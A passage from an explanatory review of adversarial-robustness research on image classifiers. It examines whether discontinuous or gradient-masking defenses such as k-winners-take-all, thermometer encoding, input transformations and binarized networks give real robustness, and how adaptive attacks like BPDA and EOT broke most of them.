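Xiao and colleagues argue that the jumps don't ruin training, even though it also searches with gradients, because training varies the weights while the attacker varies the image, and jumps are rare as the weights vary. They proved that if k is fixed and the layer is wide enough, training images that point in sufficiently different directions have no winners in common. The network can then adjust its output for one image without disturbing the others. It can even fit any labels exactly, by using one winner for each image and setting that winner's outgoing weight to the label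 divided by the winner's value.

This theorem doesn't describe the networks they trained either. If k stays fixed while the layer widens, γ shrinks toward zero. With γ = 0.1, at most ten images can have entirely separate winners, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the sets overlap in practice. They argue more convincingly that the jumps mostly average out, because the training loss sums over many images and one update changes the winners for only a few of them. The networks trained without trouble, although those with γ = 0.1 did better when γ started at 0.2 and decreased gradually.

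On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031, the new rule raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 13.1% after ordinary training. After adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples, the rule raised accuracy under attack from 43.6% to 50.7%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 83.5% to 78.9%. Xiao and colleagues also tested whether black-box attacks worked better than white-box ones, a common symptom of masked gradients. The black-box attacks did not work better. Adversarial examples made on a separately trained copy left the adversarially trained network with 67.2% accuracy. Attackers could evidently still get some help from the gradients, but this test can't rule out a stronger attack.

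They expected BPDA to fail too. They knew of no smooth approximation of the rule, and thought that an attacker who found one would have to use it in every layer, and that its errors would build up. Even if they had been right about what attackers could devise, the adversarial examples would still have existed.

### Thermometer encoding

In *Thermometer Encoding*, Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018) hoped to reduce failures by building on the idea in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks are vulnerable because they are too close to linear. In a linear score, changing every pixel value by ε in the worst direction moves the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With 3,072 pixel values, weights of ±0.01 and ε = 0.031, the score moves by about 0.95. Changing each value by ε in a random direction would typically move it by only about 0.02.

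Their remedy is to give the network a code for each pixel's brightness level in place of the brightness itself. An earlier workshop version of *Thermometer Encoding* compares rounding with two such codes. With ten levels, they work like this:

| Pixel | Rounded | One-hot code | Thermometer code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.25 | 0010000000 | 0011111111 |
| 0.34 | 0.35 | 0001000000 | 0001111111 |
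| 0.88 | 0.85 | 0000000010 | 0000000011 |

A rounded pixel still has a single weight, so its effect on the first layer rises in equal steps as the pixel gets brighter. In a code, every position has its own weight, so the effect can rise from one level to the next and then fall again, and small changes to thousands of pixels need not add up. A drawback of one-hot codes is that any two different levels differ in exactly two positions, however far apart they are. Thermometer codes preserve information about which brightnesses are similar, because the codes of neighboring levels differ in one position and those of distant levels differ in many.

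The argument doesn't depend on discarding information. The workshop paper points out that a code with 256 levels preserves everything in a stored image and still changes how the network treats it. The experiments mostly used 16 levels, each 0.0625 wide. With ε = 0.031, an attacker can push almost any pixel that isn't very dark or very bright into a neighboring level. The encoding therefore doesn't remove the perturbation, and any robustness has to come from the weights the network learns for the levels.

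Ordinary gradient attacks can't pass through the encoding, so Buckman and colleagues designed two attacks that follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the code. The weaker one moves to a valid code at every step. The stronger one allows mixtures of codes along the way and picks valid codes at the end. They used the stronger attack for both adversarial training and testing, and reported 79.16% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, up from a previous best of 50.00%. The encoding added only 0.08% more parameters, so a larger network doesn't explain the gain. Their plots also showed that the trained networks were less linear.

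The reduced linearity may mean that fewer adversarial examples exist, which would be real robustness. But a score that rises and falls from level to level is also harder to search, so a better result against one particular attack could just mean that the attack failed to find the examples that exist.

### Input transformations

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tried to remove the attack from an image before the classifier received it. They tested five transformations on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Three are simple: averaging the classifier's answers over 30 random crops, reducing each color value to eight levels, and compressing the image as a JPEG. The other two rebuild the image.

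Total variance minimization drops each pixel value with a probability of one half. It then looks for an image z that keeps the following sum small:

(mismatch between z and the values that were kept) + 0.03 × (total variation of z).

Total variation adds up the differences between neighboring pixels. Small, scattered alterations increase it, so the rebuilt image tends to leave them out.

Image quilting goes further by replacing every 5 × 5 patch of the image with a similar one from a database of a million patches cut from clean photographs, so the result contains no pixels the attacker has modified. Each replacement is either the closest match or a random choice from the ten closest.

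The attacker still influences which patches the program selects. Covering a 224 × 224 image takes about 2,000 patches even without overlaps, and each choice from a million patches carries about 20 bits, for a total of about 40,000 bits. The original image has about 1.2 million bits, so quilting discards most of the information an attacker could put into it. But naming one of 1,000 categories takes only 10 bits, and quilting can't remove the attacker's influence because the patch choices must also convey the picture's content. Quilting makes the classifier robust on a given photograph only if every permitted change leads to patches that the classifier still labels correctly, and Guo and colleagues don't prove that this holds.

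They also argued that their defenses make the search harder. In their view, the most important practical factor is whether an attacker can build the transformation into the attack. They considered a median filter weak because gradients pass through it, and concluded that a strong transformation should be non-differentiable and random. Non-differentiability obstructs only one kind of search, but randomness can lower an attacker's actual chance of success. If the best permitted change fools the classifier on 40% of the random draws, a single attempt fails 60% of the time, even for an attacker who knows everything except the draw.

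Their own results favor randomness over jumps. In one test, the attackers had the network, which Guo and colleagues had retrained on transformed images, but did not know about the transformation. The 3-bit rounding, which has jumps and no randomness, was a weak defense. Random cropping, which has no jumps, gave the best accuracy of the three stronger transformations against three of the four attacks:

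| Attack | Cropping | Total variance minimization | Quilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 66.3% | 69.7% |
| Fast gradient sign | 49.5% | 31.4% | 39.6% |
| The same, repeated | 43.9% | 41.0% | 33.2% |
| DeepFool | 44.9% | 44.7% | 34.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 41.1% | 48.4% | 30.5% |

Guo and colleagues concluded that randomness is "particularly crucial". Quilting looked best when the attackers could work only on an ordinary network. In that setting, it withstood 80–90% of the attacks, and its accuracy hardly fell as the alterations grew.

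These attackers were not adaptive, since none designed an attack around the transformation. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the reported accuracies on a different network, so the measurements were sound. But an attack that ignores quilting can fail either because quilting destroyed the information the attack needed or because the attack was designed for a model without quilting. Distinguishing these explanations requires an adaptive attack, and Athalye and colleagues found that such attacks get around defenses that rely on masked gradients.

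## The case that a discontinuity only hides the weakness

The opposing argument has four premises:

1. A failure is an input that gets the wrong output, so it exists whether or not anyone can compute a gradient there.
2. A gradient is only a means of finding such inputs.
3. A component that does nothing except remove the gradient leaves those inputs in place.
4. There are other means of finding them, and an adaptive attacker will use one.

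If all four hold, the component raises attacked accuracy until someone tries a better search, while robust accuracy stays where it was.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, observe that one working exploit proves a program unsafe, and that anyone can check the exploit by running it. A better way of proposing candidate exploits changes the order in which an attacker tries them, but not which ones work. The order still matters if the attacker can try only a limited number.

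The argument is weakest where a component does more than remove the gradient. Rounding the pixels also changes which inputs fail, and in the two-pixel example with the constant 1.38, it left no adversarial example within the budget. A failed gradient attack is still poor evidence that a discontinuity helps, but the argument doesn't show that discontinuities never help.

### Removing the gradient without making anything safer

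*Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) presents a thought experiment in which a classifier that used to report "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat" now reports only "airplane". A tiny change to the image no longer changes the output, so the gradient is gone. But the classifier still misclassifies every image it misclassified before. The attacker just has "fewer clues" about where those images are.

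*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an undefended network that keeps its final scores but rounds them extremely finely. Simple gradient attacks then fail because every gradient is zero or undefined.

The two-pixel classifier shows how little this changes. Suppose it now rounds its score, s = x₁ + 2x₂ − 1.25, to the nearest millionth. With ε = 0.10, PGD never leaves its starting point, yet (0.40, 0.40) still scores −0.05 and fools the classifier. The rounding can alter the answer only for scores within half a millionth of zero. An attacker who lowers a pixel by 0.01 still sees the score fall by 0.01 or 0.02, depending on the pixel. An attacker who has the model can also remove the rounding step, attack the remaining model and submit the result to the full system.

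Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, put the staircase at the input instead. CLEVER samples gradients around an image to estimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The staircase rounds each input value up to a multiple of 1/255, which hardly affects how the model works. Every sampled gradient is then zero, so CLEVER gives even a very fragile model a high robustness score.

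A continuous component can mask gradients almost as well as a discontinuous one. Goodfellow also replaced each jump with a narrow ramp, which makes the staircase continuous and even Lipschitz. If the ramps take up a thousandth of each step, the staircase is still flat for 99.9% of pixel values.

Jumps alone don't stop gradient attacks either. Goodfellow points out that computers round every number to a finite number of bits, so any function they compute is either constant or changes in jumps. This is also true of undefended networks, yet PGD defeats them easily because the software computes gradients from the exact formulas and ignores the rounding.

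### Kinds of gradient masking

The term "gradient masking" comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). A network can learn to mask its gradients during training, without anyone intending it. Athalye and colleagues use "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from a defense's design, and they distinguish three kinds:

| Kind | Cause | Way around it |
|---|---|---|
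| Shattered | An operation with no useful slope, such as rounding, or numerical errors | BPDA |
| Stochastic | Random choices that the defense makes on every run | Averaging gradients over many runs |
| Vanishing or exploding | A very long chain of computation, such as a network that runs in a loop | Searching over a different variable |

The last remedy applies to defenses that clean an image by repeated small corrections. The attacker searches over a variable z instead of over images x, using a function h chosen so that the cleaning leaves each image h(z) unchanged. The attacker then needs slopes only for h and the classifier, not for the long cleaning loop.

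### Recovering the slope of a staircase

Hard thresholds and rounding shatter gradients, but they can still leave enough information to recover the underlying slope. Suppose the score is 2·round(x), where "round" means rounding to the nearest 0.1. Its derivative is zero everywhere except at 0.05, 0.15 and so on, where it doesn't exist. But increasing x by 1 always increases round(x) by exactly 1, so the score rises by 2. Dividing that rise by the change in x gives 2, the slope the score would have without rounding.

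Shorter intervals are less reliable. Starting from x = 0.32, where the score is 0.6, an attacker would measure the following:

| Length of interval | Score at the far end | Rise | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2 |

Rounding moves each end of the interval by at most 0.05 and its score by at most 0.1, so the slope estimate is off by at most 0.2 divided by the interval's length. The attacker can therefore estimate the slope most easily when the jumps are finely spaced. Wider spacing requires longer intervals, and on a curved function the average slope over a long interval may lead the attacker in the wrong direction.

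An attacker who has the code needn't measure anything. BPDA runs the real defense forward to get the score, then substitutes a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient backward. Many defensive components g return something close to what they received, and for these the stand-in can be the identity, which returns its input unchanged. That turns 2·round(x) into 2x on the way back, with slope 2. For a model f behind such a component, the rule is

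∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at the point g(x).

Each step of the attack is slightly wrong because the stand-in only approximates the real component, so the attack often needs more steps than PGD on an ordinary network. The attacker still has to use the real component on the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in on both passes, the attack became many times weaker or failed completely. If a component's output doesn't resemble its input, the attacker has to construct a stand-in. For the thermometer code, they used a set of ramps.

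Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, answered Goodfellow by adding the identity version of BPDA to CLEVER. For a 121-layer network tested on ImageNet photographs, they estimated that the network's second choice would overtake the correct label at a distance of 0.142 with no transformation, 0.102 with colors cut to 3 bits and 0.115 with JPEG compression. The discontinuities no longer produced spuriously high ratings. But these figures reflect how steep the network is around the rounded images and don't measure how much of an attacker's change the rounding absorbs, so they can't rule out that rounding protects some images.

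### Finite differences and averaging

Measuring slopes from changes in the score, as in the table above, is called finite differences, and it is slow when done one pixel at a time. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) used a faster method called SPSA, which changes all the pixels at once. SPSA assigns each pixel a random sign, +1 or −1. It scores the image with every pixel shifted by δ in the direction of its sign, scores it again with every shift reversed, and divides the difference between the two scores by 2δ. Multiplying the result by a pixel's sign gives an estimate of that pixel's slope.

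On the two-pixel score, the signs (+1, +1) give a quotient of 3 and the estimate (3, 3). The signs (+1, −1) give a quotient of −1 and the estimate (−1, 1). The average of the two estimates is (1, 2), which matches the true slopes. With thousands of pixels, the estimates are noisy and the attacker has to average many more of them, but each still takes only two queries. The choice of δ matters on a staircase because, as Weng and colleagues note, a very small change will probably leave the score where it was.

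Random shifts can also smooth out the staircase. If we add a random number between −0.05 and 0.05 to x before rounding, x = 0.32 rounds to 0.3 in 80% of cases and to 0.4 in 20%, which averages 0.32. The average equals x for every other value too, so the average score is exactly 2x, with no jumps and a slope of 2.

The standard attack on randomized defenses, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), averages gradients instead of scores. It relies on the identity

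∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))],

where t is the defense's random transformation and E the average over its draws. Jumps can break this identity. In the example just given, the slope of the average score is 2, but the average of the slopes is 0, because every one of them is 0. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), which discusses heavily rounded networks, lists EOT among the easy ways past their masked gradients. For pure rounding it isn't enough by itself, and the attacker has to add BPDA or average the scores. Athalye and colleagues used EOT and BPDA together on image quilting, which is both random and full of jumps.

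Averaging gradients can work on k-winners-take-all because that function slopes between its jumps. At each of 100 steps, Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradients at 20,000 randomly shifted copies of an image.

### Attacks that see only the label

An attacker can keep searching even if the scores are hidden too. The Boundary Attack (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017, *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*) needs only the final label. It starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, such as random noise, and moves toward the original image in rounds. Each round takes a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the original the same, then a small step toward the original. The attack keeps the new image only if the label is still wrong. It also adjusts the length of the sideways steps until about half of them keep the wrong label, as expected if the boundary is nearly flat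 at that scale.

On ResNet-50, an ordinary image network, this attack found changes about as small as those found by the best gradient attacks. Its median squared change per pixel value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for DeepFool and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for the Carlini–Wagner attack.

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) reduced the number of queries by estimating a direction from the labels. At a point on the boundary, the attack tries many small random steps. It counts a step as positive if it leads to a wrong label and negative if it doesn't, then averages the signed steps. The average points roughly straight across the boundary. The attack moves in that direction, then returns to the boundary by binary search.

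Chen and colleagues proved that the error in this direction disappears as the steps shrink, if the hidden score is smooth near the boundary. Rounding the output scores finely hardly moves the boundary, so the attack still works. Rounding the input hinders the attack more, because it replaces the boundary with a jagged one made of flat faces, each perpendicular to one pixel's axis. Very short steps then reveal only the nearest face, so the attacker needs longer ones.

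### Transfer from a similar model

An attacker can also find adversarial examples on a smooth model and submit them to the defended one. The smooth model may be an unprotected copy or a substitute trained on the defended model's outputs. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* used such substitutes against masked gradients. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extended the method to decision trees, which consist entirely of hard thresholds and have no useful gradient. With 800 queries, its attacks reached misclassification rates of 96% on a commercial Amazon system and 89% on a Google one.

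Transfer is less dependable than the other methods because it works only if the two models make similar mistakes. Tramèr and colleagues report that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so a defense that claims 50% accuracy can withstand them without being robust. Transfer attacks work best when the attacker can turn the defended model into a nearly identical smooth one, and Tramèr and colleagues treat BPDA as an example of this.

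### Warning signs

Uesato and colleagues define a model's obscurity to an attack as its true worst-case risk minus the risk that the attack reveals. In terms of accuracy, this is accuracy under the attack minus robust accuracy, which is accuracy under the worst-case change to each input. If these are 60% and 5%, the obscurity is 55 percentage points. If a stronger attack lowers accuracy further, the extra drop is a lower bound on the obscurity to the first attack.

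Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing because of masked gradients:

1. Attacks that take one step do better than attacks that take many. The extra steps should help, so the longer search has probably become stuck.
2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones, although a white-box attacker has all the same information and more.
3. Attacks with no limit on the change don't always succeed. They should, since the attacker could replace the image with one from another category.
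4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
5. A larger perturbation budget doesn't raise the success rate.

These signs can be absent even when gradients are masked. In the two-pixel rounding example with ε = 0.06, a random guess hits the adversarial corner once in 144 tries, so the fourth sign appears quickly. If ten pixels all had to drop a level together, a hit would take about 62 billion tries, and the sign would not appear in any practical test.

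Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case, but researchers began to use it as a test that a defense could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found a counterexample in Parametric Noise Injection, a defense that adds random noise inside a network. Its original evaluation had shown none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues trained networks on 100 ImageNet categories, with a budget of 4/255. Under ordinary PGD, one version of the noise raised accuracy from 50.9% to 60.6%. When the attacker averaged gradients over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy was 44.5%, which is worse than with no noise. All five versions they tried fell below the plain network under this averaged attack. The masking here comes from randomness and not from jumps, but because the checklist missed it, passing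 the checklist can't rule out masking from other causes.

### Diagnosing a failed attack

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, examine the search itself instead of comparing success rates. They propose six automatic checks, each with a remedy:

| What the check detects | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The gradient is zero, or the software can't compute it | BPDA |
| The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at random points within 0.001 of the input | Averaging |
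| The search passed an adversarial example but returned a later point that isn't one | Return the best point found |
| The loss was still improving noticeably over the last ten steps | More steps or longer ones |
| The result fools the stand-in model but not the real one | A stand-in that includes every part of the defense |
| The search fails even with no limit on the change | A different loss function |

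The first check detects plain rounding, and the second detects the jagged loss of k-winners-take-all. The third problem was a programming error that Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries.

Pintor and colleagues also ran an automated version of PGD on six published models reputed to be robust. For every model, the attack failed on at least two of ten test images, even with no limit on how much it could change them. This shows that the attack was not exploring properly, so the accuracy measured under attack could be too high, but it doesn't show that the models are weak. Passing all six checks doesn't establish robustness either, as they acknowledge, just as passing its tests doesn't prove that software has no bugs.

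### Evaluations in 2025 and 2026

Recent evaluations often test for gradient masking, but some conclude more than the test supports. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) ran both SPSA and PGD on a range of models. SPSA was weaker than PGD on all but one type, and the paper concludes that the other types don't mask their gradients. This result rules out only masking that SPSA can overcome. SPSA's δ was at most 0.001, which suits smooth models. On a model that rounds colors to steps of 0.125, only about one pixel value in sixty would change level between SPSA's two queries, so the gradient estimates would be very noisy.

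*Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector, relies partly on the absence of the second warning sign, since transfer attacks did worse than white-box ones. It leaves query-based attacks and the full version of AutoAttack, a standard attack suite, to future work.

A stricter approach is to attack every component at once. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) combines EOT, BPDA and PGD. On one set of images, the system's detection score (guessing would score 50) fell from 97.7 to 76.2 under PGD alone and to 67.1 under the combined attack. On another set, PGD alone was the stronger attack, lowering a measure of how well the system locates defects to 72.1, compared with 79.1 under the combination. Evaluators therefore need to run several attacks and count the worst result for each input.

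*Auto-ART* (2026), a survey of the literature, finds no single procedure that handles masking across deterministic, randomized, multimodal and agentic systems. The same mistake also appears in privacy research. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) covers attacks that reconstruct private training data from a model. Researchers had built defenses that change the gradients these attacks follow, then tested them with unmodified attacks. Simple adaptations to the attacks recovered substantially more private information.

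### The cost of finding a failure

Defenders can accept all of this and reply that someone still has to find the failing input, which may take a lot of computation. To attack ResNet-50, DeepFool needed about 7 runs of the network and 37 gradient computations per image, while the Carlini–Wagner attack needed 16,000 of each and the Boundary Attack needed 1.2 million runs. The averaging that Tramèr and colleagues used on k-winners-take-all takes 2 million gradient computations per image.

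An attacker who must query someone else's system also faces rate limits. Chen and colleagues mention that Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests per minute, so 1.2 million queries would take about 11 hours. The operator might also notice thousands of nearly identical images and block the sender.

*Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) takes the overall consistency of its attack results as a sign that its defense, which rounds inputs, is genuinely robust. HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded in 18.7% of cases with an average of 1,923 queries, and another black-box attack succeeded in 24.3% with 2,847. Gradient attacks succeeded more often, in 31–37% of cases. But the query counts are small for black-box attacks, and the results don't show how often an attacker who used more queries would succeed.

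Some defenders try to mislead the attacker's search instead of slowing it down. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes a defense that distorts the reported scores in a consistent direction. Averaging removes random noise but not this constant bias. The defense held up better than two other defenses against attacks adapted to it, though it is aimed at attackers who learn about the model from its scores.

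Athalye and colleagues reject the time an attack takes as a measure of robustness. If an attack takes one second on one defense and ten seconds on another, they write, "the robustness *has not increased*". They are right by the definition of robust accuracy, which depends only on which inputs exist. An operator may still care whether an attack takes a minute or a year, especially if attackers have only query access. But that time tends to fall as attacks improve. In 2022, *DeltaBound Attack* introduced a label-only method that uses at most 1,000 queries, which would take about half a minute at Google's rate. A long attack time would be more reassuring if there were a proof that no faster search exists.

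Hiding failures also hurts the defender. Uesato and colleagues note that a developer who can't find a model's failures can't measure its robustness, and may release it without knowing that it can fail catastrophically. Adversarial training also becomes impractical, because it needs new adversarial examples throughout training, and finding them without gradients is orders of magnitude less efficient.

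### Points in dispute

The two sides part on six points:

- The need for gradients. Spoiling them is a real defense only if every other search is much worse.
- The margin. The open question is how many real inputs lie more than ε from the nearest jump.
- Whether the limits on defenses rest on continuity. The trilemma does, but escaping it gains little if other limits apply to discontinuous defenses too.
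- The exactness of the rule. A program can check some rules exactly, but a threshold on a learned score inherits the errors in that score.
- The hardness of finding failures. Known attacks may be expensive because the problem is hard, or because nobody has yet designed a better attack.
- Measurement error. Close to a jump, a slightly wrong reading can change the output completely, even when there is no attacker.

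## What happened to published defenses that relied on jumps or masked gradients

Since 2018, several groups have designed attacks to break published defenses that spoil the gradient, and most of the defenses lost nearly all the accuracy their designers had reported. This is evidence that spoiling the gradient does not really protect a model. Many of these defenses had no jumps, though, so the results are weaker evidence about discontinuity than one would expect from the number of failures.

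### Nine defenses from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine papers at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other partly, under the budgets the defenders had set.

| Defense | Source of masking | Defenders' result | Accuracy under the new attack |
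|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Jumps | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | Jumps and randomness | Over 60% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality, which flags unusual inputs | Nearest-neighbor search | Their own adaptive attack never succeeded | At most 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning, which switches off units at random | Randomness | Tested only with one-step attacks | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
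| PixelDefend, which redraws the image to look more typical | Very long computation | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN, which swaps the image for a similar one from an image generator | Very long computation | 70% or more | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None | Claim stood | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | 16% | 15% |

Most rows use a budget of ε = 0.031 per pixel value. Cascade adversarial training uses 0.015, and the budgets for the input transformations and Defense-GAN are measured in Euclidean distance.

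Thermometer encoding alone was already down to 1% accuracy at half the budget. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 80%, which the new attack cut to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training kept without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the training examples, because a network learns to resist the attack used to generate them, and Buckman and colleagues had used one that worked poorly on the encoding. Buckman and colleagues' own results included a warning sign. Adversarial examples made for a different network cut accuracy to 67%, while an attack with full access, which should have been at least as strong, cut it only to 80%.

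Against the input transformations, the attackers picked a wrong category at random for each ImageNet photograph and made the classifier choose it every time, at the smallest budget Guo and colleagues had considered. This is harder than causing just any error. Averaging over the random crops defeated cropping, which has no jumps. BPDA defeated rounding and JPEG compression, and combining the two techniques defeated the two methods that rebuild the image. The jumps therefore added one step to the attack. Guo and colleagues told the attackers that quilting might hold up better against someone who doesn't know exactly how it works.

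Those two are the only rows where jumps are the main source of masking. The nearest-neighbor detector looks similar but is continuous, because the distance to an image's nearest neighbor doesn't jump even when the neighbor changes. Its slopes still mislead an attacker, since they describe only the current neighbors, which change as the image changes. Athalye and colleagues avoided this problem by ignoring the detector and making adversarial examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of them, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

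"Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization", which proposed random resizing as a defense, dismissed an attack that averages over many random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues used averaging to reduce the defense's accuracy to zero, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

Defense-GAN resisted attacks best, partly by accident. Its generator can produce adversarial examples, and on average these need only 1.46 times as much change to the original image as those for an undefended network. A perfect search for the closest generated image would leave such an example unchanged, but the actual search is imperfect and alters it slightly, which can make the attack fail. BPDA still succeeded on 45% of the images.

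### Thirteen defenses tested more carefully

Defenders responded by testing more of their work with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that almost no new defenses were tested this way in 2017, a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. They then attacked thirteen defenses from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, using only known techniques. Most of these defenses added no robustness. At least three contain jumps by design: k-winners-take-all, a filter based on the Fourier transform, and a set of low-precision networks called EMPIR.

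For k-winners-take-all, Xiao and colleagues reported 13.1% accuracy under attack after ordinary training and about 50% after adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. Plots showed that this happened because changing an image by less than 0.1% was enough to make the loss jump to a new level, where it stayed roughly constant until the next jump. Averaging the gradient over many nearby images smoothed out these jumps and reduced the accuracies to 0% and 0.16%.

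The second figure is more damaging because an adversarially trained network with ordinary ReLU units kept 43.6% accuracy under attack in Xiao and colleagues' own tests. That 43.6% may be somewhat too high, but the gap is still very large. One explanation, as with thermometer encoding, is that the defended network trained on examples from an attack that didn't work. Tramèr and colleagues also raise the possibility that the swings in its scores are large enough to create adversarial examples around images that a smoother network would classify correctly and confidently. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. If the first is right, training on stronger examples might help, but the averaging attack is far too slow to repeat throughout training.

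Xiao and colleagues expected BPDA to fail for lack of a smooth approximation to their rule. Tramèr and colleagues didn't need BPDA, so they never tested this prediction. They left finding such an approximation as an exercise for the reader.

The Fourier filter was meant to stop attackers who change only a few pixels but may change them by any amount. It breaks an image into wave patterns, keeps the k strongest and rebuilds the image from those. Like the output of a k-winners-take-all layer, its output jumps when one pattern replaces another among the k strongest. Its designers claimed over 75% accuracy on handwritten digits against changes to 55 pixels. This was implausible because earlier research had found that changing 25 pixels is enough to alter the label people give. The designers had tested the filter only on adversarial examples made for a network without it. Tramèr and colleagues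 included the filter in the gradient computation and ran a standard attack, which needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 for undefended networks. The filter has usable gradients between its jumps, so the attack needed neither a stand-in for the filter nor averaging.

EMPIR takes a majority vote among three networks. One is ordinary, and the other two round their internal values to 2 bits and their weights to 2 or 4 bits. The original evaluation reported 13.5% accuracy at ε = 0.1. Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy to 1.5% at ε = 0.031, a perturbation limit less than a third as large, by running PGD on the average of the three networks' outputs. The defenders' code already contained a differentiable stand-in for the rounding. An attacker has to fool at least two networks to overturn a unanimous vote, so the attack must have fooled at least one low-precision network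 in those cases.

Other defenses among the thirteen failed for reasons unrelated to jumps. One of them combined several networks through an error-correcting code. Each network answers a different yes/no question about the image, and the defense picks the label whose pattern of answers fits best. Its designers reported 57% accuracy at ε = 0.031 and nearly 40% at ε = 0.5. The second number can't be right, because at ε = 0.5 an attacker can turn every image the same gray. The designers cited the drop in accuracy at larger ε as evidence against gradient masking. But the reported accuracy was high because the defense used a chain of logarithms and exponentials that cancel out mathematically but produce large numerical errors on a computer. Removing the chain and changing the loss function lowered accuracy to below 20%. Running the attack repeatedly, aimed at each wrong label in turn, lowered it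 to under 5%.

Another defense, an ensemble of deliberately dissimilar networks, doesn't seem to mask gradients, but it looked strong because it was tested weakly. Its designers ran PGD for only ten steps and reported 48.4% accuracy at ε = 0.01. Tripling the step size cut that to 26%, and running 250 steps cut it to 10%. Restarts, followed by a different attack that moves along the boundary between labels, reduced it to zero.

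A defense that fails against a white-box attacker might still stop one who can't see inside it. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) tested this on nine defenses, including k-winners-take-all and the error-correcting code. The attacker trained a substitute network on the defended system's answers, then transferred adversarial examples from it. Under this attack, seven of the nine defenses improved accuracy by less than 25 percentage points over an undefended network. The test favors the defenses, because transfer is unreliable and the paper left out attacks that search by querying the defended system directly.

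### Binarized and low-precision networks

Engineers quantize networks mainly to save memory and time, but some researchers have suggested that low precision also makes them robust. Rounding the activations, the values that units pass to the next layer, makes a network discontinuous. Rounding only the weights doesn't, since they are fixed once training ends and the output still varies continuously with the image.

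In *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, Gupta and Ajanthan (2020) tested binarized networks, the extreme case of quantization, where each quantized number has only two possible values. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 for two common network designs.

| Network and attack | Full precision | Binary weights | Binary weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|
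| ResNet-18, PGD | 0% | 27.0% | 8.6% |
| ResNet-18, PGD from 20 starting points | 0% | 17.9% | 1.9% |
| ResNet-18, improved PGD | 0% | 0% | Under 0.1% |
| VGG-16, PGD | Under 0.1% | 47.3% | 78.0% |
| VGG-16, PGD from 20 starting points | 0% | 38.5% | 59.3% |
| VGG-16, improved PGD | 0% | 0% | Under 0.1% |

The VGG-16 with jumps looks like the most robust network in the table by a wide margin under ordinary PGD, but it has almost no accuracy left under the improved attack.

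The improved attack multiplies all the network's output scores by one constant. Suppose a binarized network scores 200 for "cat", the correct label, and 0 for "dog". PGD's usual loss turns these scores into probabilities, and its gradient is proportional to 1 minus the probability of the correct label. Here that is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero in standard 32-bit arithmetic. If the attacker multiplies both scores by 0.01, they become 2 and 0, the probability of "cat" becomes 0.88, and 1 minus that probability rises to 0.12. The ranking of the labels hasn't changed, so the classifier gives the same answers, but PGD now has a gradient to follow. The scaling also makes the scores' gradients a hundred times smaller, which doesn't matter to a version of PGD that uses only their signs. Gupta and Ajanthan give two ways to choose the constant, one of them based on how strongly the network amplifies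 small changes in its input.

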